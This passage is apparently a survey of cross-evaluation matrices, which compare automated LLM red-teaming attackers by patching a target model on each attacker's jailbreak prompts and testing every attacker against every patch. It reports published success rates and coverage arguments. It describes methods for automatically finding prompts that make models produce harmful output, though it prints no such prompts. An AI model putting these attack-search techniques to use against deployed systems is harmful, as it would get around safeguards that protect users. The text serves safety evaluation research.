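# Cross-evaluation matrices as a measure of vulnerability coverage

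## What a cross-evaluation matrix is and how one is built

A cross-evaluation matrix is a table for comparing methods that search for failures in a language model. Researchers use each method to attack the same model. For each method, they then train a separate copy of the model to resist the attacks that method found, and they test every method against every copy.

A cross-evaluation matrix is meant to show how much a search for a model's failures has missed. If a developer finds a thousand prompts that make a model misbehave, those may be nearly all there are or just variations on a single weakness, and there is no complete list of the model's failures to check them against. The matrix uses the attacks found by a second method in place of that list. If a copy of the model trained on method A's attacks also withstands method B's, then B probably found little that A had missed, but if B's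 attacks still succeed, A probably missed something. Most of the problems with these matrices arise because these inferences can be wrong.

### Attackers, judges and patches

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. With language models, people first did this by hand, writing prompts and reading the responses. In automated red-teaming, a program writes the prompts, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes the aim as replacing costly manual testing. The program is usually another language model, and it usually learns by reinforcement learning. It writes a prompt, the model under attack responds, the response is scored for harmfulness, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. A method that generates prompts this way is called an *attacker*. The model it attacks, before anyone has altered it, is the *target model*, though many papers call it the victim.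 *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a recent large attacker, which its developers trained against several models and also tried on agent systems, in which a language model acts through software tools.

The score comes from a *judge*, the classifier or person that decides whether a response counts as harmful. In *AutoRed* (2025), the judge is Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that takes the prompt and response and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". An attacker's *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of its prompts that draw a harmful response. Some papers instead report the *defense rate*, which is 100% minus the ASR.

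Papers define ASR in different ways. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) defines it as the share of harmful behaviors that the attacker elicits, rather than the share of prompts that work. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) allows ten prompts per behavior and counts a success if any of them works. If each prompt had an independent 10% chance of working, the ASR would be 10% on a per-prompt count and 65% on a best-of-ten count. Published cross-evaluation matrices generally use the per-prompt count.

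A high ASR doesn't show how much the attacker missed. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one attacker that succeeded with 98% of its prompts, but the prompts were almost identical. Measuring how much the prompts differ helps only partly. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that prompts could look well spread on the usual measure, a distance between numerical representations of sentences, and still fall into only a few categories of harm. Researchers therefore use a less direct test, in which they patch the model and see which attacks still work.

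The patch is a round of *safety fine-tuning*, which trains a finished model further on examples of safe behavior. Here the examples are one attacker's prompts, each followed by a refusal. The result is a *patched model*.

### The protocol

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment on one target model with six attackers. Yun and colleagues repeated it on four target models. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) named it the "Cross-Attack Framework" in *Stable-GFlowNet*. The steps are nearly the same in all three papers.

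1. Choose a target model and train every attacker against it. Yun and colleagues allow each reinforcement-learning attacker the same number of scored attempts, so that none gains by searching longer.
2. Draw a fixed number of prompts from each trained attacker. All three papers use 1,024.
3. Pair each prompt with a refusal.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the target model on each attacker's pairs. Six attackers give six patched models.
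5. Run every attacker's prompts against every patched model and against the unpatched target, and let the judge score the responses. Kwon and colleagues sample five responses per prompt, average the judge's scores, and count the prompt as a success if the average exceeds 0.5.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random choices. Each repetition is a *seed*, and three is the usual number.

For the refusals in step 3, Lee and colleagues and Yun and colleagues instruct the target model to refuse each prompt and keep its responses. Kwon and colleagues attach a stock refusal instead, and they also add existing safety datasets to the training data for every patch. This makes their table harder to interpret, because some of each patched model's resistance comes from the shared data. The table has no column for a model patched with the shared data alone, which would show how much.

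Step 1 has exceptions too. Kwon and colleagues use one rival attacker, Jailbreak-R1, as its developers released it, without retraining it on the target model. Yun and colleagues train their own attacker differently from its rivals. Every so often, they patch the target with the prompts found so far and start a new attacker against the patched version. This is the central idea of their method, and it adds only about 6% to the training time. But the matrix tests attackers against patched models, and theirs has already trained against such models, while its rivals have trained only against the original.

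Training the attackers takes far longer than patching. Yun and colleagues needed about 22 and a half hours to train one attacker against a small target model, and Lee and colleagues' slowest attacker took more than five days. The long training time probably explains why studies use few seeds and why step 5 relies on *fixed attackers*, which are trained on the unpatched model and reused unchanged. A *retrained attacker* is trained from scratch against the patched model, so filling a six-by-six table with retrained attackers would take thirty-six more training runs per seed.

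In all three papers, the judge that scores the table also rewarded the attackers during training. An attacker that has learned to exploit a quirk of the judge therefore gets credit for it both in training and in the table. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier limits their results, and that the real harm of a response is often subjective and depends on context.

### How to read one

Write a(j|i) for the ASR of attacker j on the model patched with attacker i's prompts, and a(j|0) for the ASR of attacker j on the unpatched target, its baseline. The *blocked share* is the part of attacker j's original success that the patch removes:

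blocked share = 1 − a(j|i) / a(j|0)

A value of 1 means the patch stopped everything attacker j could do before, and 0 means it made no difference. The table below uses invented figures for three attackers. Each cell gives the ASR, with the blocked share in parentheses.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch (baseline) | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Patched with A's prompts | 2% (0.98) | 6% (0.90) | 10% (0.50) |
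| Patched with B's prompts | 48% (0.40) | 3% (0.95) | 15% (0.25) |
| Patched with C's prompts | 64% (0.20) | 45% (0.25) | 1% (0.95) |

A row shows how well one patched model resists each attacker. The model patched with A's prompts does well, with no attacker succeeding more than 10% of the time. A column shows one attacker's success rate against each model. Attacker A's rate drops from 80% to 2% on its own patch, but only to 48% on B's and 64% on C's.

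The *diagonal* cells (2%, 3% and 1%) show how each patched model does against the attacker whose prompts it trained on. Low numbers there are unsurprising. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes a defender's robustness to its own training opponent as expected, and *Jailbreak-Zero* warns that better refusal of behaviors a model has trained on may be memorization. The diagonal is mainly a check that the fine-tuning worked. If a patched model were still vulnerable to its own attacker, the rest of its row would reflect a bad patch and give little evidence of what the attacker had found.

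The evidence about missed failures is in pairs of off-diagonal cells. Suppose A's patch blocks 90% of B's success, while B's patch blocks 40% of A's. This suggests that A found most of what B found and a good deal more. We can call this pattern *asymmetric dominance*, though the term has an unrelated meaning in consumer research.

The baseline row, which gives each attacker's success rate against the unpatched model, is easy to skip but necessary for judging how much a patch helped. Patching the model with B's prompts cut attacker A's success rate from 80% to 48% and attacker C's from 20% to 15%. The patch therefore blocked two fifths of A's success but only a quarter of C's. Without the baseline, the patch would seem to work much better against C, because C's success rate after patching is lower.

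The blocked share also has weaknesses. It goes negative if a patch makes an attack work better. It is unstable when the baseline is small. At a baseline of 2%, or roughly 20 working prompts out of 1,024, a change of five prompts moves it by about a quarter. It is undefined when the baseline is zero, as it was for one of the six attackers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which found no working prompt against the unpatched target.

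Papers also differ in how they lay out the table and which rates they report. Yun and colleagues put patched models in rows and attackers in columns, print defense rates, and label the baseline row "None". Kwon and colleagues put attackers in rows and patched models in columns, print ASRs, and give the baseline in the first column. A high number therefore means a successful defense in the first table but a successful attack in the second. Kwon and colleagues' table also has nine attackers but only four patched models, so five of the attackers have no diagonal cell.

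### Tables that look similar

A *transfer table* shows how the same attacks perform against different models, none of which has been trained on them. Lee and colleagues, for example, take prompts from attackers trained against a small Gemma model and test them on ten other models. The result is evidence about whether models share weaknesses, but only indirect evidence about whether an attacker found most of the weaknesses in any one model. Yun and colleagues include a table that is easier to confuse with a cross-evaluation matrix. They use the prompts that each attacker found on one small model to patch nine others. The rows are patches, as in their main table, but the columns are models and each cell is an average over the attackers, so no cell shows how a single attacker performs against a single patch.

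A leaderboard lists finished defenses against known attacks. The main results table of *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), for example, has defenses as rows, including a "No Defense" row, jailbreak techniques as columns, and ASRs in the cells. The defenses do not correspond one to one with the attacks, so there is no diagonal and no pair of cells to compare. Such a table ranks defenses but does not measure how thoroughly any attacker searched. *CHASE* (2026) falls between a leaderboard and a cross-evaluation matrix. It trained one defender on prompts from an older attack, PAIR, and another on prompts from its own attacker, using the same two-stage procedure for both, which amounts to two rows of a cross-evaluation matrix.

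A cross-evaluation matrix resembles cross-validation mostly in name. In cross-validation, an analyst splits one dataset at random, trains on all but one of the parts, tests on the part held out, and repeats with a different part held out each time. Because the parts are samples of the same dataset, differences between rounds are mostly noise, and the analyst reports the average. The parts in a cross-evaluation matrix come from attackers that search in different ways, and the researcher studies the differences between cells.

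### Earlier tables of the same design

Researchers in artificial evolution faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they evolved two populations against each other, such as simulated pursuers and evaders, and could not easily tell whether either was improving. A pursuer's success against its current opponents may stay flat while both sides get better, or while both cycle through the same strategies. In *Tracking the red queen*, Cliff and Miller (1995) addressed this by waiting until a run had ended, then playing the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one. They displayed the scores as shaded cells in a grid. The rows of this grid are generations from a single run, rather than rival methods as in a red-teaming matrix, and the grid is only half full because individuals do not play opponents from later generations.

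These grids became a standard tool known as CIAO plots, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". In their inventors' idealized examples, steady progress appears as a smooth gradient and cycling as diagonal bands, but actual plots proved harder to read. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) counted 22 published plots. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern that some researchers had taken for cycling, but none had regular bands. Using a simple evolved version of rock-paper-scissors, the paper showed that irregular cycling or random drift can produce a tartan, and it recommended supplementing the plot with analysis specific to the problem.

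A more similar method comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. In *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*, Im, Jiang and colleagues (2016) compared two such pairs by testing each generator against the other pair's discriminator, which gives a two-by-two table with the original pairs on the diagonal. They then divided the first discriminator's error rate on the second generator's images by the second discriminator's error rate on the first generator's images. A ratio below 1 favors the first pair. If attackers replace generators and patched models replace discriminators, this ratio has the same form as the headline figure of Yun and colleagues, which divides A's success on B's patch by B's success on A's. Yun and colleagues cite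 neither Cliff and Miller nor Im and colleagues, so the red-teaming version may well have been invented independently.

Im and colleagues also compared the two discriminators' error rates on real images held out of training, a check that the later version lacks. They declared a tie unless the rates were about equal, because a discriminator that has overfitted its training images makes the contest unfair. A red-teaming equivalent would check that the two patched models respond similarly to ordinary prompts. Yun and colleagues run six general benchmarks, but only on the original target and the model patched with their own attacker's prompts.

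*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) extends the swap to tournaments among many generators and discriminators, and cautions that win rates from different tournaments cannot be compared. The row averages that Yun and colleagues report have the same limitation. In the invented table, the model patched with B's prompts has an average ASR of 22%. Without attacker A, the same model's average would be 9%.

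## What published matrices have found

Two groups did much the same with image classifiers five years before Lee and colleagues ran this procedure on a language model. They found that a defense built against one kind of attack often did not carry over to another kind. In the language-model tables, defenses carry over fairly often, but much more in one direction than in the other.

### Image classifiers

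A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that can make a classifier mislabel it. Types of perturbation differ in what the attacker may change. An L∞ attack may alter every pixel, but each only slightly. An L1 attack limits the sum of all the changes, so it can alter a few pixels heavily, and an L2 attack lies between the two. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested these three types, an attack on the image's JPEG-compressed form, and an "elastic" attack, which warps the image by shifting its pixels. It used six or seven strengths of each type, for a total of 32 attacks.

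Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against each attack in turn, on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, and ran all 32 attacks against the trained classifiers. Their grid has about a thousand cells, compared with 36 in the table by Lee and colleagues. Each attack is a short numerical optimization of 50 or 100 steps per image at test time, so they could run it from scratch against each classifier. Every attacker in the grid was therefore retrained, which was not the case in the red-teaming studies.

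Training against elastic attacks helped mainly against elastic attacks. Training at the higher strengths generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other types, so a defense against one attack can leave a model more exposed to others. Classifiers trained on L2 attacks did slightly worse against L∞ attacks than classifiers trained on L∞ itself, but better against every other type. Kang and colleagues took this as "some evidence" that L2 attacks are the better of the two to train on.

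They also showed that the choice of attack strengths can change the result. When they deliberately cut the grid to ranges of strength that did not match across attack types, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full grid.

Kang and colleagues trained each classifier against one type of attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in some cases no classifier can resist several types at once. Their proof uses an artificial task with two sources of evidence for the correct label, a single feature that small noise cannot overturn and a large number of features that are each very weak but informative in combination. A little noise on every feature (L∞) reverses the weak features but not the strong one, while a large change to one feature (L1) reverses the strong one but barely affects the sum of the rest. One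 of the attacks therefore defeats the classifier whichever source it relies on. For suitable noise levels, its error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for L∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts of the image.

On real images the conflict was milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained one classifier on L∞ attacks and another on L1 attacks, using CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. The first got 71.0% of images right under L∞ attack, and the second got 66.2% right under L1 attack. Without any trade-off, a single classifier could reach 66.2% even if the attacker picked the more damaging type for each image. Their best classifier trained on both types reached 61.1% against such an attacker, compared with 53.1% for the one trained only on L1 attacks and 16.4% for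 the one trained only on L∞ attacks.

On handwritten digits, the best classifier trained against both L∞ noise and rotations reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with the 91.4% that would have been possible without a trade-off. Its accuracy dropped to 62.6% against an attack that combined a small amount of each, so a model that withstands two attacks separately may still fail against a mixture of them.

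Neither study presents its grid as evidence that one attack found more failures than another. An L∞ attack and an elastic attack search different sets of changes by definition. Red-teaming attackers, by contrast, all write prompts and could in principle write the same ones, so a gap between two of them looks more like a difference in how well each searched, and the language-model studies present it that way.

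### Patches from more diverse attackers

The main language-model tables all include an attacker based on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet learns to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of seeking the best one, so a prompt that scores half as well should turn up half as often. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee and colleagues added a second stage, labeled MLE, in which a fresh attacker learns to imitate all the high-scoring prompts the first one found. They expected the two stages together to produce prompts that were both effective and varied, and those prompts to make a better patch.

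The test used Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model, as the target. Two of the five rival attackers, SFT and ICL, imitate existing collections of harmful prompts and get no feedback from the target. REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty learn from feedback, and PPO + Novelty also gets a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones. The fifth is the GFlowNet without its second stage. The table gives each attacker's mean ASR in percent and the standard deviation over five runs.

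| Patched with prompts from | SFT | ICL | GFlowNet | GFlowNet + MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.47 ± 0.15 | 18.50 ± 2.38 | 11.93 ± 0.64 | 92.27 ± 0.71 |
| ICL | 0.45 ± 0.13 | 15.18 ± 1.33 | 10.82 ± 1.06 | 82.50 ± 4.11 |
| REINFORCE | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 17.21 ± 1.85 | 11.09 ± 0.58 | 81.09 ± 1.48 |
| PPO + Novelty | 18.31 ± 2.38 | 0.39 ± 0.21 | 11.57 ± 1.02 | 85.16 ± 1.09 |
| GFlowNet | 0.45 ± 0.20 | 17.68 ± 2.12 | 11.13 ± 0.39 | 88.07 ± 1.06 |
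| GFlowNet + MLE | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 1.68 ± 0.38 | 0.74 ± 0.09 | 3.75 ± 0.58 |

The published table has two more columns, for REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty as attackers, and every cell in them is zero. PPO + Novelty had found no working prompts to begin with. REINFORCE's near-identical prompts had almost always worked on the unpatched model, but they failed against all six patched models. The first two figures in the PPO + Novelty row look swapped.

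Only the bottom row differs much from the others. Against the unpatched model, GFlowNet + MLE succeeded with 85.16% of its prompts. The five other patches left that rate between 81% and 92%, and the SFT patch, if anything, raised it. GFlowNet + MLE's own patch cut the rate to 3.75%. The same patch cut the plain GFlowNet's rate from 11.57% to 0.74%, whereas the plain GFlowNet's own patch only reduced it to 11.13%.

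Lee and colleagues concluded that the model patched with their method's prompts was the most robust to attacks it had not trained on, and that none of the other patched models could defend against their attacker. They attributed this to the diversity of the prompts. The patch also seemed to have little effect on general performance, since scores on six general benchmarks changed by at most about one percentage point.

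Yun and colleagues then built a table in which this winning method came second. They label the full two-stage method GFlowNet, and their own attacker, Active Attacks, adds periodic patching of the target during the search. They ran six attackers against four small target models, with three seeds each. The table below shows defense rates in percent, not ASRs, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Patched with prompts from | ICL | SFT | REINFORCE | PPO + Novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks | Average |
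|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 98.57 ± 0.17 | 99.38 ± 0.32 | 9.73 ± 8.59 | 33.89 ± 46.75 | 9.34 ± 6.74 | 22.62 ± 11.29 | 45.59 ± 7.34 |
| ICL | 99.28 ± 0.51 | 98.93 ± 0.00 | 13.25 ± 9.33 | 34.24 ± 46.50 | 20.67 ± 5.52 | 28.84 ± 7.36 | 49.20 ± 7.36 |
| SFT | 99.25 ± 0.46 | 99.25 ± 0.46 | 38.48 ± 43.59 | 34.15 ± 46.57 | 49.12 ± 36.14 | 52.38 ± 26.82 | 62.10 ± 25.61 |
| REINFORCE | 98.99 ± 0.45 | 98.99 ± 0.45 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 66.44 ± 46.91 | 88.09 ± 11.49 | 73.47 ± 17.29 | 87.66 ± 7.38 |
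| PPO + Novelty | 99.15 ± 0.85 | 99.15 ± 0.85 | 76.11 ± 33.79 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 79.95 ± 28.22 | 76.79 ± 26.90 | 88.53 ± 15.08 |
| GFlowNet | 99.64 ± 0.24 | 99.64 ± 0.24 | 99.90 ± 0.14 | 67.90 ± 45.39 | 99.80 ± 0.28 | 68.72 ± 25.52 | 89.27 ± 11.53 |
| Active Attacks | 99.80 ± 0.00 | 99.80 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 97.10 ± 4.10 | 99.93 ± 0.09 | 99.19 ± 0.64 | 99.31 ± 0.60 |

ICL and SFT hardly ever succeed, even against the unpatched model, so the differences between patches come almost entirely from the other four attackers. The Active Attacks patch stops at least 97% of every attacker's prompts. Active Attacks also stands out for how many of its own prompts get past the other patches, each of which lets through about a quarter or more of them. Against the unpatched model, however, its ASR was about 77%, behind GFlowNet and REINFORCE at about 90% each.

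Unlike in the image grids, patching against one attacker in this table also never did much harm to the defense against other attackers. Across all four target models, no patch lowered the defense rate against any attacker by more than about 1.2 percentage points, and most raised it. For example, a patch built from REINFORCE prompts raised the defense rate against GFlowNet from 9% to 88%, even though REINFORCE tends to repeat one prompt.

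Averaged over the four target models and all six attackers, the defense rate was 39.59% with no patch, 81.48% with the REINFORCE patch, 82.86% with PPO + Novelty, 91.00% with GFlowNet and 99.71% with Active Attacks. With the Active Attacks patch, the lowest-scoring of the four models had a defense rate of 99.31%.

Yun and colleagues put most weight on the direct comparison between their attacker and GFlowNet. The figures they headline are for Qwen, where Active Attacks succeeded with 31.28% of its prompts against GFlowNet's patch, and GFlowNet with 0.07% against theirs. They report the ratio as a 440-fold advantage, though the smaller figure amounts to less than one prompt in 1,024. The gap itself does not depend on that one model:

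| Target model | ASR of Active Attacks on GFlowNet's patch | ASR of GFlowNet on Active Attacks' patch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.32% | 0.26% |

Yun and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty. In both cases, the version that patches the target during the search was the stronger attacker, so the benefit is not limited to GFlowNets. In samples of the prompts, Active Attacks covered 6 of the 11 categories of harm that their judge recognizes, while most of the rival methods covered only one. The researchers conclude that the prompts from successive rounds together achieve "wide coverage of the multi-mode distribution", meaning they reach many separate groups of effective attacks.

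If the prompts cover many weaknesses, they might also protect models that weren't used to generate them. Yun and colleagues tested this by reusing the Qwen prompts to patch nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Models patched with Active Attacks prompts had average defense rates between 97.49% and 99.35%, the best result on eight of the nine. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the GFlowNet patch scored 99.71% and the Active Attacks patch scored 99.32%.

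GFlowNet's patch did much worse on the other eight models, with defense rates between 56% and 91%. On the three larger Qwen models, it fell behind the patches from ICL and SFT, although those methods' prompts had almost never worked on the original target. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for instance, had a defense rate of 61.91% with GFlowNet's patch and 76.37% with ICL's. Except at the top, a patch's rank on one model was a poor predictor of its rank on another.

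### Counting distinct attacks

Success rates alone may not show that an attacker is repeating itself. Kwon and colleagues therefore also reported the number of *unique attacks* in each cell. They grouped an attacker's successful prompts by similarity and counted the groups. Their own attacker, Stable-GFlowNet, compares prompts in pairs during training to avoid estimating a quantity that makes ordinary GFlowNets unstable.

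They used the same Qwen target as Yun and colleagues, with a newer version of the judge, Llama Guard 3. The attackers include two of a different kind. Rainbow Teaming works through a fixed grid of topics and styles, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker trained against several models. Their table lists attackers in rows and patches in columns. Each cell gives the ASR in percent over three trials, with the average number of unique attacks in parentheses. A plain 0 means no prompt worked in any trial.

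| Attacker | No patch | GFlowNet patch | Jailbreak-R1 patch | Rainbow Teaming patch | Stable-GFlowNet patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 2.54 ± 0.43 (21.00) | 0.52 ± 0.15 (5.33) | 0.72 ± 1.16 (7.33) | 0.94 ± 0.45 (9.67) | 0.10 ± 0.10 (1.00) |
| SFT | 0.23 ± 0.06 (2.00) | 0.07 ± 0.11 (0.67) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.52 ± 0.06 (5.33) | 0.20 ± 0.00 (2.00) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 91.70 ± 2.95 (3.00) | 0.03 ± 0.06 (0.33) | 0 | 0.03 ± 0.06 (0.33) | 0 |
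| PPO + Curiosity | 36.75 ± 5.56 (4.00) | 0.10 ± 0.00 (1.00) | 0.03 ± 0.06 (0.33) | 0.03 ± 0.06 (0.33) | 0 |
| GFlowNet | 93.75 ± 4.40 (17.67) | 4.69 ± 0.61 (5.00) | 19.86 ± 11.28 (7.67) | 64.13 ± 29.35 (14.00) | 0.03 ± 0.06 (0.33) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36 ± 1.07 (75.33) | 2.96 ± 0.49 (30.33) | 0.26 ± 0.25 (2.67) | 4.82 ± 0.88 (5.67) | 0.55 ± 0.44 (5.67) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.11 ± 1.53 (33.00) | 0.33 ± 0.11 (3.33) | 0.46 ± 0.25 (4.67) | 1.76 ± 0.29 (18.00) | 0.23 ± 0.15 (2.33) |
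| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55 ± 2.87 (134.00) | 22.53 ± 7.91 (43.33) | 56.25 ± 8.35 (87.67) | 83.24 ± 1.87 (110.00) | 0.75 ± 0.39 (7.33) |

One figure in the first column is doubtful. The table gives Rainbow Teaming an ASR of 66.11% against the unpatched target, but elsewhere Kwon and colleagues report that 38 of its 1,024 prompts succeeded, which is under 4%. The lower figure fits their remark that the method's success rate is low.

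In the unpatched column, attackers with similar success rates differ widely in their number of unique attacks. PPO, GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet all succeed with more than 90% of their prompts, but PPO has only 3 unique attacks, GFlowNet about 18 and Stable-GFlowNet 134. Jailbreak-R1 has an ASR of only 7.36% but 75 unique attacks, so almost every success was different from the others. PPO fails almost completely against every patch, while Stable-GFlowNet keeps 43 unique attacks against GFlowNet's patch and 110 against Rainbow Teaming's.

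Kwon and colleagues base their main inference on a comparison of GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet. After the target was patched with GFlowNet's prompts, 22.53% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded, whereas only 0.03% of GFlowNet's succeeded after the reverse patch. They conclude that their method, Stable-GFlowNet, finds "a more comprehensive set of attacks" and that the resulting defense generalizes further. Their patch also reduced Jailbreak-R1's attack success rate to 0.55%, which they take as evidence that Stable-GFlowNet's prompts were broad enough to cover the attacks of a larger model that reasons before it writes. Whether GFlowNet or Jailbreak-R1 ranks higher depends on whether one compares raw success rates or the shares of attacks blocked.

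Two further checks support the comparison. The four patched models scored between 60.1% and 60.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 60.4% for the original, so none of the patches worked simply by making the model refuse everything. Kwon and colleagues also rescored the attacks on the unpatched target with ShieldGemma, a judge not used in training. GFlowNet's ASR was 91.4% and Stable-GFlowNet's 93.6%, close to the original figures, while Jailbreak-R1's fell from 7.36% to 2.6%. The two GFlowNets' success therefore depends little on quirks of Llama Guard.

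The two Qwen tables show the same broad pattern, but some of the cells they share differ. Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet's ASR fell from about 91% against the unpatched model to 0.2% against its own patch, while Kwon and colleagues found a drop from 94% to 4.7%. Kwon and colleagues cite Active Attacks but did not include it among their nine attackers, so their table does not show which of the two newer methods would withstand the other.

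### Attackers and defenders trained together

Several recent studies train an attacker and a defender together, often called self-play, so that each learns from the other's latest moves. This produces many versions of both models but not necessarily a cross-evaluation matrix. *GPT-Red* reports that its attacker had non-trivial success against every model it trained against, and in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* the jointly trained attacker performed about as well as the established methods PAIR, GCG and TAP. Both results describe one attacker facing a series of targets, without a separate patch for each rival.

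*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports a matrix for attacks spread over several turns of conversation, with the original model and the trained version each playing attacker and defender, which gives four combinations. The main results change one role at a time. On two sets of harmful requests, the trained defender gave in to the original attacker significantly less often than the original did at all three Qwen checkpoints and at five of six Gemma checkpoints. Training improved the attacker less consistently. The trained attacker was significantly better than the original at all six Gemma checkpoints, but for Qwen it was better at only one of three on the first set of requests and at none on the second. Self-play can therefore produce a clearly better defender even when the attacker has barely improved.

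*FORK* (2026) has the fullest grid of this kind. It alternated four rounds of training for an attacker with four for a guardrail, which the researchers could also remove for comparison. The attacker had five attempts at each of 65 training cases and could learn from the refusals. The researchers then ran each of the four attackers against each of the five guardrails, including the one they started with. The design resembles the grids Cliff and Miller used for evolved pursuers and evaders, except that here early versions are also tested against later ones.

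Averaged over the four attackers, the ASR fell from 51.0% against the starting guardrail to 36.5% after one round of guardrail training and 32.7% after two. Most of the improvement came in these first two rounds. The success rate on ordinary tasks stayed between 81.5% and 85.6% throughout, so the guardrail did not improve by blocking legitimate work. Each new attacker also did better than its predecessor against the guardrail it had just trained on, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. There were so few cases that each 1.6-point gain amounts to about one case.

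Unlike the tables by Yun and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues, the *FORK* grid has no single strongest attacker. The third attacker was the strongest against the starting guardrail and the first two trained ones. The second attacker, an older version, was the strongest against the third trained guardrail, and the newest attacker was the strongest against the fourth. *FORK* describes the attackers as having "complementary strengths".

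## What coverage means and when a matrix can estimate it

Coverage is the fraction of all existing failures that a method has found. Published matrices report success rates, but not the number of failures found or the total number that exist. Inferring coverage from those rates therefore requires several assumptions, as does a claim like Kwon and colleagues' description of their framework as a test of "defensive coverage".

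### Three quantities and their weights

A *failure mode* is a group of inputs that make a model misbehave for the same underlying reason. A model's *vulnerability set* is all the failure modes it has within a stated threat model, whether or not anyone has found them. The threat model specifies what an attacker may do and which responses count as harmful. Once each mode has a weight, two kinds of coverage follow:

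discovery coverage = weight of the modes an attacker has found / weight of the whole set

patch coverage = weight of the modes a patch has closed / weight of the whole set

The two can differ a lot. For example, a patch that taught the model to refuse everything would have complete patch coverage, even if it came from an attacker that had found only one mode.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define the *residual risk* of software as the probability that the next test input triggers a bug that testing has not yet found. This probability depends on who supplies the input, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources than the tester.

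If each mode is weighted by how often it occurs in use, and each input triggers at most one mode, residual risk is the overall failure rate times one minus the discovery coverage. For example, if a model fails on 2% of inputs and testers have found the modes behind 90% of those failures, the residual risk is 0.2%.

These quantities are meaningful only once someone has specified the vulnerability set. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, points out that a vulnerability is a violation of some security policy, and that policies differ between organizations. A server that answers address lookups from anyone on the internet is working correctly if its owner meant it to be public but is vulnerable if the owner meant it to be private. Likewise, detailed advice on drug doses from a language model might be a failure in a public chatbot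 but the purpose of a hospital tool. In a cross-evaluation matrix, the judge sets the policy, so the vulnerability set can include only failures that the judge can recognize.

Spring also finds no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities in modern software is limited in practice. If it is unlimited, the share of vulnerabilities found, counted one by one, is zero or undefined. Measuring coverage by counting requires a bounded set and a rule for deciding when two prompts belong to the same failure mode. Insults could count as one failure mode or fifty, depending on whether each targeted group is counted separately.

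Coverage depends as much on how failure modes are weighted as on which ones are included. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, note that ten defects in an obscure settings menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Suppose a model has ten failure modes, one of which accounts for 90% of the failures in ordinary use but only 5% of the harm. An attacker that finds only this mode has a discovery coverage of 10% by count, 90% by frequency and 5% by harm. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which is about the reliability of language models in general, also treats coverage as covering the most "failure mass" rather than providing one fix for each category of error.

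Each cell of a cross-evaluation matrix is an average over the prompts that one attacker happens to write, so a mode counts in proportion to how often that attacker triggers it, not according to any of these weightings. The table by Kwon and colleagues, which gives both success rates and numbers of unique attacks, shows how much this can matter. The patch built from Jailbreak-R1's prompts reduced GFlowNet's per-prompt success rate by 79% but its number of unique attacks by only 57%.

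### The argument in four premises

Suppose that A's patch blocks 90% of attacker B's success. The conclusion that A had found about 90% of the vulnerability set depends on four premises:

1. B's finds are a representative sample of the vulnerability set.
2. B's finds are independent of A's, so that A's having found a mode makes B neither more nor less likely to find it.
3. A blocked attack is a closed vulnerability. For a claim about discovery, the patch must also close the modes that A found and no others.
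4. The rates in the table are accurate.

Premise 3 fails if a patch stops only certain wordings of an attack, and premise 4 can fail when a study has few seeds. Each has its own section below. Premises 1 and 2 are about sampling and are the assumptions behind a standard method for counting wild animals.

### Counting fish and counting failures

To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. Later the biologist makes a second catch and counts the marked fish in it. If the second catch is a random sample, the marked share of the catch should match the marked share of the pond. With n1 fish in the first catch, n2 in the second, m marked fish in the second catch and N in the pond:

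m / n2 = n1 / N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m

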